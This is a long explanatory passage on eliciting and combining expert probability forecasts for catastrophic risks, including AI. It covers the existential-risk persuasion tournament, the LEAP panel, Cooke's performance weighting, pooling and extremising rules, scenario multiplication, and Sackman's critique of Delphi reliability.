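Different expectations about the pace of AI explain only a little of this disagreement. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. The median superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the median expert's rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times before.

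Specialised knowledge doesn't seem to explain the gap either. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks, though they could not all have studied each of these subjects in depth. A reader discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement pointed out that the median estimate for extinction through nuclear war was 0.55% among experts and 0.074% among superforecasters. The experts' figure is about seven times higher, close to the eightfold difference for extinction from AI. The two groups may have differed in how readily they believe in disasters of any kind, which would shift all of a group's estimates in the same direction.

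In both groups, the participants who did best at reciprocal scoring gave lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts in the top fifth, the median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 3%, compared with 12% for AI experts overall. This is weak evidence that 3% is the better figure, because only five experts were in that top fifth. Superforecasters also outscored experts only because they were better at predicting one another, as would be expected in a small community that often discusses forecasts. However, Karger and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated how high other people's long-range estimates would be.

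### Who was right about the near-term questions

By autumn 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports almost identical accuracy for superforecasters and for experts forecasting in their own fields. The best and worst groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference. A sample of educated members of the public was 1.82 standard deviations less accurate than the median participant.

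Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. They forecast how well AI systems would score on three benchmarks of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

| What happened | Probability given by superforecasters | Probability given by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
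| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold standard by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong in all four results, but this is weaker evidence for the value of subject knowledge than four independent results would be. Rapid progress in language models lay behind all four, so anyone who expected that progress would have done better on each.

Another possible explanation is that specialists tend to expect their field to move fast, and in 2022 the AI specialists happened to be in a field that did. Experts expected more technological progress than superforecasters on both AI and climate, but they were more accurate only on AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that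 year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

Neither group beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and another that extended the current trend. Many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits such rules. But the no-change rule would give every new kind of catastrophe a probability of zero, so this result doesn't justify using that rule to estimate risks.

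The institute had hoped that near-term accuracy would show whose long-range estimates to trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of each risk by 2100. The most accurate quarter of participants were not consistently more or less worried than the rest, so the first 38 answers don't show whether 12% or 2.13% is the better estimate.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

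In June 2025 the institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that will run for at least three years. It has 339 experts in computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. Panellists answer questions with written resolution rules, explain their reasoning and earn more if their forecasts prove accurate. LEAP is not a classical Delphi study either, because panellists don't see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own within the same survey. When the organisers repeat a question, panellists have seen months of news in between.

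The experts and superforecasters agreed more in LEAP than in the earlier tournament, though most LEAP questions were about AI's progress rather than its dangers. Murphy and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups on 69% of the forecasts they compared. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts did on 26% and more on 4%. For example, the median expert thought driverless vehicles would provide 20% of American ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the median superforecaster thought 8%. But superforecasters expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2040, while experts expected 25%.

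The experts' opinions differed little by profession. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of professions, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists, for example, were not clearly more sceptical than people who work at AI companies, although the groups were small enough that moderate differences could have been missed. Organisers therefore can't assume that choosing experts from a range of professions will give them a balance of opinions.

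Superforecasters' views have since moved closer to those of the experts. The survey asks panellists to rate AI's likely impact on society by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On some questions, the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts. They expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected.

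Both groups may still be underestimating the pace. In the same survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the longest task AI could complete at that level of reliability would be one that takes a human 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed.

LEAP also shows that a survey answer can be mistaken for a probability. The first version of its report gave the average expert's probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030 as 23%. The experts had been estimating what percentage of LEAP panellists would, in 2030, choose the rapid scenario as the best description of events. An expert who was certain that 23% would choose it, and therefore that most would not, would also have answered 23%. After readers objected, the institute corrected the wording, including in its summary,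 *Introducing LEAP*.

### Weighting panellists by their answers to test questions

Organisers can test how well their experts forecast instead of choosing between experts and forecasters. In Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he developed at Delft in the 1980s, organisers ask each panellist test questions from the panel's field. The organisers already know the answers or will soon learn them. When they combine the answers to the real questions, they give more weight to panellists who did better on the test questions.

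For each test question, a panellist gives three numbers: one that the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. These divide the possible values into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call those expected shares *p* and the shares that actually occur over *N* questions *s*. The mismatch is:

*D* = Σ *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

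The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated person would have a mismatch at least this large by luck. Cooke calculates it by comparing 2*ND* with a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. A score near 1 means the panellist's ranges fit the outcomes well, and a score near 0 means a perfectly calibrated person would very rarely have such a large mismatch.

Panellists could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also scores information, which is higher when the ranges are narrow. The information score is the sum of *p* × ln(*p*/*r*) across the intervals, where *p* is the panellist's probability for an interval and *r* is the share of the plausible range that the interval covers. A panellist's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information.

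Suppose two panellists answer 20 test questions about percentages. Panellist A gives answers like 10, 30 and 70, while panellist B gives answers like 20, 25 and 30.

| | Panellist A | Panellist B |
|---|---|---|
| True values in each interval, lowest to highest | 2, 8, 9, 1 | 4, 6, 6, 4 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | 0.29 | 1.78 |
| Calibration × information | 0.24 | 0.011 |
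| Share of the weight | 96% | 4% |

B sounds far more knowledgeable, and B's information score is six times as high. But the true answer fell outside B's 90% range on eight of 20 questions instead of the expected two, which makes B's calibration score so low that B has almost no influence. Organisers often also set a minimum calibration score, which would reduce B's weight to zero.

In real studies this rule gives much better results than equal weights on the test questions, but that proves little because the same questions determined the weights. Robert Clemen raised this objection in 2008. He removed one test question at a time, calculated the weights from the rest and scored the forecast for the missing question. Weighting by performance did better than equal weights in only nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Cooke replied that the procedure was biased against his model,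 because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight just when the model is used to predict that question.

Abigail Colson and Cooke tried a fairer test in 2017 with 33 studies. They calculated weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the combined forecasts on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand.

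Whether performance weighting is better than equal weighting depends on what one wants from a forecast. On the new questions, the performance-weighted forecasts had about 75% of the equal-weight calibration score but were twice as informative, so they scored higher when Colson and Cooke multiplied the two measures. An engineer who needs a usable range may accept the poorer calibration, but someone worried about rare disasters might reasonably prefer the wider range from equal weights, because a surprise could do so much harm.

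A bigger difficulty for catastrophes is finding test questions that measure the right skill. The model assumes that people who do well on the test also do well on the real question. For a panel on storage tanks, questions about leaks at other plants would be a fair test. For AI risk, the obvious test questions are near-term ones about AI, but in the persuasion tournament near-term accuracy was unrelated to estimates of long-term risk. Weighting participants by that accuracy would not have consistently raised or lowered the panel's estimate. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts for calibration among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

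### How recruitment shapes the answer

A panel made up entirely of experts can still misrepresent the views of its field, because specialists who worry about a risk have more reason to spend hours taking part. Suppose a field has 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 put the likelihood of a catastrophe at 20% and 800 put it at 2%. The mean for the whole field is 5.6%. If 30% of the worried specialists accept an invitation but only 10% of the others do, the panel's mean is 9.7%. If half of the worried specialists accept and the others' rate stays at 10%, the mean is 12% and the median rises from 2% to 20%, because the worried specialists are now a majority of the panel.

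Something like this may have happened in the persuasion tournament. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement quoted figures from the full report showing that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading threat to humanity. The readers also quoted dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. One reader suggested that the experts who signed up and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox ideas, but the organisers had not measured personality, so this is a guess. Because the groups differed in attendance and dropout as well as expertise, the gap between their estimates can't be attributed to expertise alone.

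Surveys of AI researchers have had related problems. Murphy and colleagues note that in a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, experts who worked on theoretical AI were more likely to respond and more likely to be concerned. LEAP's recruiters listed about 4,000 experts, and 280 of them took part. Among policy specialists, 11% took part, compared with 3.5% of people in the industry. When the organisers gave more weight to under-represented groups, their main results stayed the same. But they couldn't adjust for how worried people were about AI, because they couldn't observe this in people who never replied.

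Adding more people from the same background to a panel doesn't remove the errors that come from their shared training. Superforecasters also share habits, such as starting from base rates, which will mislead all of them if the future differs sharply from the past. Their shared underestimate of AI progress is consistent with this. However, Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about AI risk.

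Panellists' wishes may also influence their estimates. In a 2011 study of this desirability bias in Delphi surveys, Philipp Ecken, Tobias Gnatzy and Heiko von der Gracht found that people tended to rate a development as more probable if they wanted it to happen. The overoptimistic forecasts for green hydrogen and carbon capture would fit that pattern. But the expectation may also come first, if people choose to work on a technology because they think it will succeed.

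The direction of the bias is harder to predict for catastrophes. Nobody wants one, so wishful thinking should lower the estimates, and people whose company builds the technology have a further reason to think it safe. But researchers who have spent their careers on a danger, or who want governments to act on it, have reasons to give a high number. Some may knowingly do so to express a preference. Paying for accuracy discourages this on questions that resolve soon, but not on questions about 2100, which will be scored too late to affect the panellists.

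Organisers can at least make the panel's composition clear. They can draw invitations from a list compiled before anyone knows who is interested, publish how many people declined or dropped out, and ask every panellist before the first round how worried they are and what outcome they want. Readers could then see how much the panel's estimate would change if the proportion of worried panellists were different.

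## Combining the panel's answers into one probability

After the last round, the organisers combine the panel's answers into one number, and their choice of formula can change the result more than the rounds did. Over the eight-week debate about AI risk in 2023, the mean estimate of all 22 participants fell from 14.5% to 12.1%. The median of their first estimates was 3.5%, so using the median instead of the mean at the start would have lowered the panel's figure by nearly five times as much as the debate did.

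### Three rules for the same five answers

Suppose five panellists put the probability of a disaster at 0.1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 50%. The table shows their answers combined by three common rules, where *p* is a panellist's probability, *n* is the number of panellists and *o* is the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*).

| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)/*n* | 12.6% |
| Median | the middle answer | 2% |
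| Geometric mean of odds | (*o*₁ × … × *o*ₙ)^(1/*n*) | odds of 0.0297, or 2.9% |

Dividing the pooled odds by one plus the odds converts them back into a probability. The geometric mean of odds is also known as the log-odds mean, because averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. If the disaster would cost $1 billion, the expected loss is $126 million using the mean but $29 million using the geometric mean of odds.

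*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that the correct rule depends on how the answers came about. The mean is correct when one of several accounts of the situation applies and nobody knows which. If each of the five panellists is equally likely to have the right account, the probability of the disaster is the sum of one fifth of each answer. The panellist who said 50% contributes 10 percentage points, so the mean can't fall below 10% whatever the other four say.

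The geometric mean of odds suits panellists who have all seen the same evidence and misjudge it independently, with errors as likely to double the odds as to halve them. In *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) consider these conditions implausible and think forecasters differ mainly because they use different information.

The median ignores how far away the extreme answers are. This helps when those answers are mistakes, but it also discounts a warning from the only panel member who has noticed the danger. Changing one extreme answer at a time shows how differently the median and other rules for combining answers behave.

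| Panel | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |
| Highest answer is 90% instead of 50% | 20.6% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Lowest answer is 0.001% instead of 0.1% | 12.6% | 2% | 1.2% |

If one panellist's estimate changes from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean falls by more than half. That sensitivity is useful if the panellist has good evidence for such a low figure, but few people can tell those two probabilities apart.

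An answer of 0% makes the geometric mean zero, whatever everyone else says. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, accept this result unless another forecaster says 100%. Other researchers replace 0% with a slightly higher figure, but the pooled probability then depends on the figure they choose. If the lowest of the five panellists had said 0%, replacing it with 0.01% would give a pooled probability of 1.8%, and replacing it with 0.0001% would give 0.7%.

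### How the rules score on resolved forecasts

The most relevant comparison for Delphi is *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* (Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2021). They tested up to 21 rules for combining forecasts on three sets: 25 forecasts about whether published research findings would replicate, 155 about world events, and another 304 about world events. The first two sets came from panels that used the IDEA protocol, so people had discussed their answers before giving final ones.

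On each set, the rules' Brier scores differed by at most 0.04, which the researchers thought too little to justify a firm ranking. A mean pushed towards 0% or 100% performed most consistently. In every set, the plain mean was among the worst rules on at least two of four measures, and the median was among the worst on at least one.

The simple rules rank differently in other data. In forecasting tournaments with human participants, the median generally beat the mean, according to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026). Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, found the reverse when he asked 15 language models, without internet access, about 94 events that took place after their training data ended. The mean had a Brier score of 0.313 and the median 0.343, while the log-odds mean did worse than both. All three rules did worse than answering 50% every time, which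 would have scored 0.25. The mean probably did best of the three because it usually stays closer to 50%, which helps when forecasters are confidently wrong.

Peng and colleagues combined the forecasts of 1,121 pairs of language models. The mean of the two forecasts scored at least as well as both models in 66% of pairs, and the log-odds mean did so in 61%. When the researchers instead learned a weight for each model from other questions, the figure rose to 96%. Learning weights made far more difference than the choice between the two means, but it requires many questions with known outcomes, which panels on catastrophes don't have.

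These comparisons don't show which rule to use for rare risks. In the three sets that Hanea and colleagues used, 19% to 52% of the events happened or findings replicated. The rules give similar results when answers are moderate. For answers of 20%, 30% and 40%, the mean is 30% and the geometric mean of odds gives 29.3%. The rules diverge when answers differ by factors of ten or more, but the resulting errors barely worsen the Brier score. If the true probability of the disaster is 2.9%, reporting 12.6% worsens the expected score by less than 0.01.

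Organisers should therefore choose a rule before they see the answers. Otherwise, someone could pick the mean to get an alarming figure or the median to get a reassuring one. If organisers also publish the individual answers, readers can apply a different rule.

### Extremising

All three rules give a result between the lowest and highest answers, but the right probability is sometimes outside that range. Four people who each move from even odds to 70%, as in the earlier example, should together say 97% if their evidence is separate and 70% if it is the same. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar point out that you can't tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

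Extremising pushes a pooled forecast further from 50% to allow for separate evidence. One common method raises the pooled odds to a power *d*:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^*d*

With *d* = 1, the five panellists' combined estimate stays at 2.9%. With *d* = 1.5, it falls to 0.5%. With *d* = 5, the formula multiplies all their odds together, which would be right if they had started from even odds and held entirely separate evidence. The result is a probability of about one in 44 million, although one panellist thinks the disaster is as likely as not.

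*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* gives another reason to extremise, which applies to the mean but not to the median. Someone who should say 1% can be 20 points too high but not 20 points too low, so random errors pull the average towards 50%. Tammet and colleagues report that extremising has improved scores in forecasting tournaments. They cite, among others, *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014), which used data from more than 1,300 experts.

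Extremising is harder to justify once panellists have shared their evidence. If they have read one another's rationales and taken them into account, each final answer already reflects facts that only one person knew at the start, and extremising counts those facts again. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), averaging is sensible when evidence overlaps heavily. In Seaver's experiment, contact between group members had already made their probabilities more extreme and less well calibrated, so extremising would probably have worsened calibration further.

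The extremised mean still did well in Hanea and colleagues' study, even on the two sets of forecasts that people had discussed. But the researchers used the outcomes to choose the strength of the adjustment, which organisers can't do when the outcomes are unknown. The setting that worked best for the replication forecasts would turn the five panellists' mean of 12.6% into 0.04%. About half of those research findings replicated, so a setting tuned to them is poorly suited to events that almost never happen.

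For rare risks, extremising away from 50% may push the estimate in the wrong direction. According to *Skew-Adjusted Extremized-Mean* (2016), the forecast should move away from the probability people started from, which need not be 50%. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) gives the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. If the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%, the forecasters have seen signs of rain, so the combined forecast should be above 30%.

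Suppose the five panellists all started from a base rate of 1%. Their pooled 2.9% then means that, on balance, they found reasons to worry. To extremise away from the base rate, apply the power to the distance between the two in log-odds:

extremised log-odds = base log-odds + *d* × (pooled log-odds − base log-odds)

With *d* = 1.5, the result is 4.8%, more than nine times the 0.5% from the usual method. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) uses such a starting point in its method, as a base rate that the experts and the decision-maker all know. An unprecedented risk has no such base rate, so organisers can't tell which direction to move the estimate and are safer not extremising.

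### Pooling ranges and distributions

When the question is about a quantity, panellists can give a range as well as a best estimate. In the table below, two panellists estimate what share of a company's storage tanks will leak. Each gives a low value, a median and a high value (the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles), as in Cooke's classical model.

| | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| First panellist | 4% | 6% | 8% |
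| Second panellist | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Average of their three values | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Average of their distributions | 4.2% | between 8% and 20% | 38.9% |

Averaging the three values produces a range centred on 18%, a figure that both panellists consider very unlikely. To average the distributions instead, organisers take each possible share of leaking tanks and average the two panellists' probabilities that the true share is lower. (The figures in the last row assume that each panellist's probability is spread evenly between the stated values.) The pooled distribution is wide because it gives weight to both panellists' estimates.

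The difference matters to a company that would go bankrupt if more than a quarter of its tanks leaked. The pooled distribution gives that outcome a probability of about 36%, while the averaged values put it below 5%. A report that gives only the central estimate, 18%, leaves out the risk of bankruptcy.

Pooling can't repair ranges that were too narrow. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used language models as Delphi panellists and averaged their full distributions for questions about melting ice sheets. On other questions, whose answers they could check, the panellists' ranges contained the true answer in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. Organisers also need to tell panellists what the ends of a range mean. Hanea and colleagues treated panellists' bounds as 5th and 95th percentiles without having asked for those percentiles, and suspect that this is partly why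 averaging the distributions gave mediocre results.

A range is harder to interpret when the question is whether a single event will happen. If a panellist says 10%, with a range from 5% to 20%, no outcome can show that the range was wrong. A survey can avoid this problem by asking how bad the damage would be, because panellists can then answer with a distribution over levels of harm. In the 2025 survey of AI risks, panellists spread 100 points over five levels. Averaging the points at each level pools their distributions, but quoting only the top level leaves out the points the panel gave to the lower ones.

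### Disagreement, sampling error and uncertainty about the risk

A range printed beside a panel's estimate may describe how much the panellists disagree, how precisely the organisers measured the panel's mean, or how uncertain the risk itself is. Readers can easily confuse the three. In the table below, larger panels give the same five answers as before, with a fifth of the panel choosing each.

| Panellists | Standard deviation of the answers | 95% confidence interval of the mean |
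|---|---|---|
| 50 | 19 points | 7.3% to 17.9% |
| 500 | 19 points | 11.0% to 14.3% |
| 5,000 | 19 points | 12.1% to 13.1% |

The standard deviation measures how much the panellists disagree and stays the same however many take part. The confidence interval indicates how much the mean would vary if the organisers drew other panels at random from the same pool of people. Its width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of panellists, so a hundred times as many people make it a tenth as wide. With 5,000 panellists, the interval is only one percentage point wide, although a fifth of them said 0.1%, another fifth said 50% and nobody gave an answer inside it.

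Uncertainty about the risk itself need not shrink at all. If everyone in the pool shares a bias *b* and their answers have a standard deviation of *σ*, the expected squared error of the mean is:

*b*² + *σ*²/*n*

Recruiting more people reduces only the second part, so the shared bias remains however large the panel is.

To estimate the third kind of uncertainty, organisers need evidence about how reliable the panel is. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, compare this to judging a weather forecaster. If the forecaster is wrong on one in 20 of the days they predict sun, people can have 95% confidence in their next forecast of sun. That figure comes from the forecaster's record, and agreement among forecasters can't replace it. A panel on catastrophes has no comparable record, so its organisers may only be able to calculate a narrow confidence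 interval that leaves out most of the ways the estimate could be wrong.

### Consensus thresholds

Some organisers announce a consensus when a set share of the panel gives similar answers. For probabilities, the rule might require 70% of panellists to be within five points of the median. The five panellists don't meet it at first, because only three of them (60%) are within five points of the median of 2%. If the fourth lowers their estimate from 10% to 7%, the share rises to 80% and the panel has a consensus, although the risk hasn't changed and one panellist still puts it at 50%.

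Even the four who now agree give answers from 0.1% to 7%, a seventyfold difference. A threshold in percentage points is easy to meet for rare events because all low answers are close together on that scale. Organisers could instead require answers to be within a factor of two or three of each other, which would at least reveal this kind of disagreement.

Dropouts can produce a consensus too. If the panellist who said 50% leaves after the first round, three of the remaining four are within five points of the new median. The panel then meets the threshold without anyone changing an answer, and the mean falls from 12.6% to 3.3%.

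Reaching the threshold is not evidence of accuracy, because the calculation uses only the panellists' answers and never compares them with what happened. A panel that misses the threshold may still produce a good pooled estimate, since errors in opposite directions may cancel. Organisers who want to describe agreement can publish the distribution of answers, which gives readers more information than whether the panel passed an arbitrary threshold.

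### Multiplying the steps of a scenario

Instead of asking for the probability of a disaster directly, organisers can divide the route to it into steps. An attacker might have to obtain a tool, break into a network, avoid detection, reach a critical system and disable it. Panellists estimate the probability of each step on the assumption that all the earlier ones have happened, and the organisers multiply:

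P(disaster) = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × … × P(step 5, given steps 1 to 4)

Errors in the same direction grow quickly when the probabilities of successive steps are multiplied. If five steps each have a 50% probability, the final probability is 3.1%, but a panel that estimates 70% for each step gets 16.8%, more than five times too high. Multiplication also reduces confidence in safety claims that depend on several components. Barrett and colleagues examined part of an argument that an AI system posed no unacceptable cyber risk. All seven components of that part had to hold, so 95% confidence in the conclusion required 99.3% confidence in each component. They caution that this calculation treats the components as independent.

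Panellists can also distort a risk model if they overlook the words "given the earlier steps" and treat the steps as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps and there is an even chance that the attacker is highly skilled. A skilled attacker succeeds at each step 90% of the time and an unskilled one 10% of the time. Before the attack starts, each step has a 50% chance of succeeding, and multiplying the five figures gives 3.1%. But an attacker who gets through the first step is probably skilled and will probably get through the rest, so the true probability of completing all five is 29.5%.

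The order of the calculation matters for the same reason. If one panellist gives 90% for each of five steps and another gives 10%, averaging their answers step by step and then multiplying gives 3.1%. Multiplying each panellist's own answers first and then averaging gives 29.5%. The second method keeps each person's view of the scenario intact, so it is usually better when panellists disagree about something that affects every step.

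A single scenario also leaves out other ways for the disaster to happen. If three separate routes each have a probability of 3.1%, the probability that at least one succeeds ranges from 3.1% (if they always succeed together) to 9.4% (if no two can). Organisers who miss a route will understate the total, even if the panel estimates every listed step perfectly.

Despite these dangers, dividing a risk into steps makes the questions clearer. A panellist who can't say how likely an AI-assisted cyberattack is to cause a billion dollars of damage may know how often intruders avoid detection. Murray and colleagues separate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage it does. They argue that such a model shows which uncertain step most needs more research and where a safeguard could block the whole route to harm. It also helps panellists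 find out what they disagree about, since two whose final figures differ tenfold may agree on four steps out of five.

Risk models can also carry panellists' uncertainty through to the result. For each part of the model, Murray and colleagues ask for a best estimate and a range, and fit a probability distribution to them. They then use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from every distribution and calculates the risk. The results form a distribution of the final risk, which is more informative than a single product.

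The width of that distribution depends on whether the errors at different steps are linked. Suppose there are five steps, and the probability of each could be anywhere from 30% to 70%, with every value equally likely. If the computer draws each step separately, high values tend to offset low ones, and 90% of the results lie between roughly 1% and 6%. If the same bias affects every step, so that all five have the same value, 90% of the results lie between 0.3% and 14.5%. Simulations that draw every step separately will therefore make the result look too certain when panellists share a bias. Organisers can run the model both ways and publish both ranges.

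## Whether a second panel would give the same answer

A Delphi probability would have been somewhat different if other people with the same qualifications had been on the panel, and anyone who uses it needs to know how different. A method of estimation is reliable if equally qualified panels give similar answers to the same questions. Dalkey compared this to reproducibility in experiments, since another analyst who follows the same steps with other experts should get similar results. Organisers rarely recruit a second panel to test whether the answers are similar.

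### Agreement between panels and accuracy

If one panel puts a risk at 20% and another puts it at 50%, at least one of them is wrong by 15 percentage points or more, so panels that disagree widely can't all be accurate. Agreement doesn't prove that the panels are right, because they may share a mistake.

An experiment from the 1930s shows how easily this happens. The psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to predict how many members the US Communist Party would have the following year, and varied what he told them beforehand. *Delphi Assessment* (Sackman, 1974) reproduces the results.

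| Information given | People | Middle half of the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 246 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| Correct membership for the past five years | 376 | 33,000 to 38,000 |
| The same figures multiplied by five | the first 246 again | 160,000 to 180,000 |

The false figures made people agree far more closely than before, but on a number about five times too high. Two panels drawn from this group would have given nearly the same answer.

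The formula for the expected squared error of a panel's mean, *b*² + *σ*²/*n*, leads to the same conclusion. (As before, *b* is the shared bias, *σ* the standard deviation of the individual answers and *n* the number of panellists.) If chance decides who is on which panel, then on average:

squared gap between the two panels' means = 2*σ*²/*n*

Half the squared gap therefore estimates *σ*²/*n*, the part of the error that comes from the chance selection of panellists. The gap contains no information about *b*. Two panels that say 10% and 14% suggest a random error of about 2.8 points, but both could still be about 20 points too low.

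If two panels answer the same large set of questions, researchers can measure reliability as the correlation between their answers. In the theory of psychological tests, neither panel's answers can have a correlation with the truth higher than the square root of the reliability, so if the reliability is 0.5, the limit is 0.71. Sackman put the limit at the reliability itself, which is too low. But a high correlation doesn't show that the panels gave similar probabilities. If one panel's probabilities are always twice the other's, the correlation is still 1.

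### Group size and the choice of panellists

Dalkey tested how reliability depends on group size by reusing the answers from his 1968 experiments. He drew pairs of groups at random from all the students' answers, calculated each group's median on 20 questions and correlated the two sets of medians. The average correlation rose steadily as the groups grew. He could not explain why the rise was roughly a straight line between three and eleven members.

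Some increase is to be expected, because individual errors partly cancel in a larger group. If *r* is the correlation between two individuals' answers, and each group's answer is the mean of *n* members, the correlation between two groups is:

*nr* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.2, the correlation is 0.43 for groups of three, 0.73 for groups of eleven and 0.88 for groups of 30.

Dalkey expected groups to be more reliable than individuals only if the answers in the whole pool of experts were not too distorted and each group's members were chosen at random. He added that small advisory groups are "probably never selected at random". Organisers invite people they know or people their contacts recommend, so two organisers with different contacts draw from different pools.

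Larger panels don't remove that difference. Suppose the average opinion in an organiser's network varies from network to network with a standard deviation of *τ*. The expected squared gap between two organisers' panels is then:

2(*τ*² + *σ*²/*n*)

If *σ* is 20 points and *τ* is 5 points, two panels of ten people typically differ by about 11 points, and two panels of a thousand still differ by about 7. But if both organisers recruit from the same small circle, their panels will agree more closely than two random samples of the field would, and readers may mistake a shared outlook for reliability.

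### Sackman's critique

In a critique that RAND itself published in April 1974, Harold Sackman examined about 150 Delphi studies and compared usual practice with the American Psychological Association's standards for tests and questionnaires. He concluded that conventional Delphi was "unreliable and scientifically unvalidated" in principle and probably in practice, and that governments and companies should stop using it until experiments had shown its worth. He conceded that he had not proved this for most applied studies, many of which he hadn't seen.

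Sackman found that Delphi organisers seldom tested their questions as psychologists do when they develop a questionnaire, by trying out many and discarding those that are ambiguous or redundant. Many Delphi questions were too vague to have an answer. His deliberately extreme example was a question about when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. The answer is the sixteenth century if the term includes printed books, the 1920s if it includes radio, and the twenty-first century if it means two-way computer services throughout the industrialised world. He compared such questions to inkblots, because people read their own ideas into them. Panellists also answered quickly. Sackman timed himself as a panellist in one study and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each.

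He also objected that nobody defined "expert". Reports rarely explained how organisers had chosen the panel or what qualified its members. The consultancy Arthur D. Little had used Delphi to advise the US government on a safe level of exposure to asbestos. According to a *New Yorker* article that Sackman cites, only one member of its health panel had no financial ties to the asbestos industry. A panel without those ties might well have chosen a different level.

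Sackman doubted that expertise mattered much. In a study of future communication services in the home, 25 housewives and 26 experts had given very similar forecasts. But similar forecasts don't show that the two groups were equally accurate, and in the 2022 tournament on threats to humanity, members of the public were much less accurate than the experts and superforecasters on the questions that had resolved.

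Tests of reliability were rare. Dalkey reported some reliability coefficients, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6, which Sackman considered marginal for a useful questionnaire. The coefficients also came from answers given after feedback, when panellists were no longer answering independently. In a 1969 study by McLoughlin, two groups of experts separately forecast the dates of the same 55 developments. For developments expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. The forecaster Joseph Martino considered the two groups highly consistent. Sackman replied that the uncertainty was still seven years either way, which is a lot for events expected within about 20 years.

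Sackman's figure overstates the uncertainty in a single group's estimate, because the difference between two groups' estimates includes the random errors of both. If those errors are independent and equally large, one group's error has a standard deviation of about 2.5 years (3.54 divided by the square root of 2), so its estimate is uncertain by about five years either way. That range is still wide, and it doesn't include any error shared by both groups.

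The charge of induced consensus drew on an experiment that the psychologist Muzafer Sherif published in 1936. Sherif put people in a dark room with one fixed point of light, which seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. People who judged alone how far it moved gave widely differing answers, but when two or three people heard one another's answers, they soon settled on a common figure. Sackman argued that panellists likewise follow a median when a question gives them little else to go on. He also mentioned a Delphi study of the 1952 US presidential election, in which seven panellists converged over four rounds on Adlai Stevenson as the winner. Dwight Eisenhower won, but one wrong forecast is weak evidence against a method.

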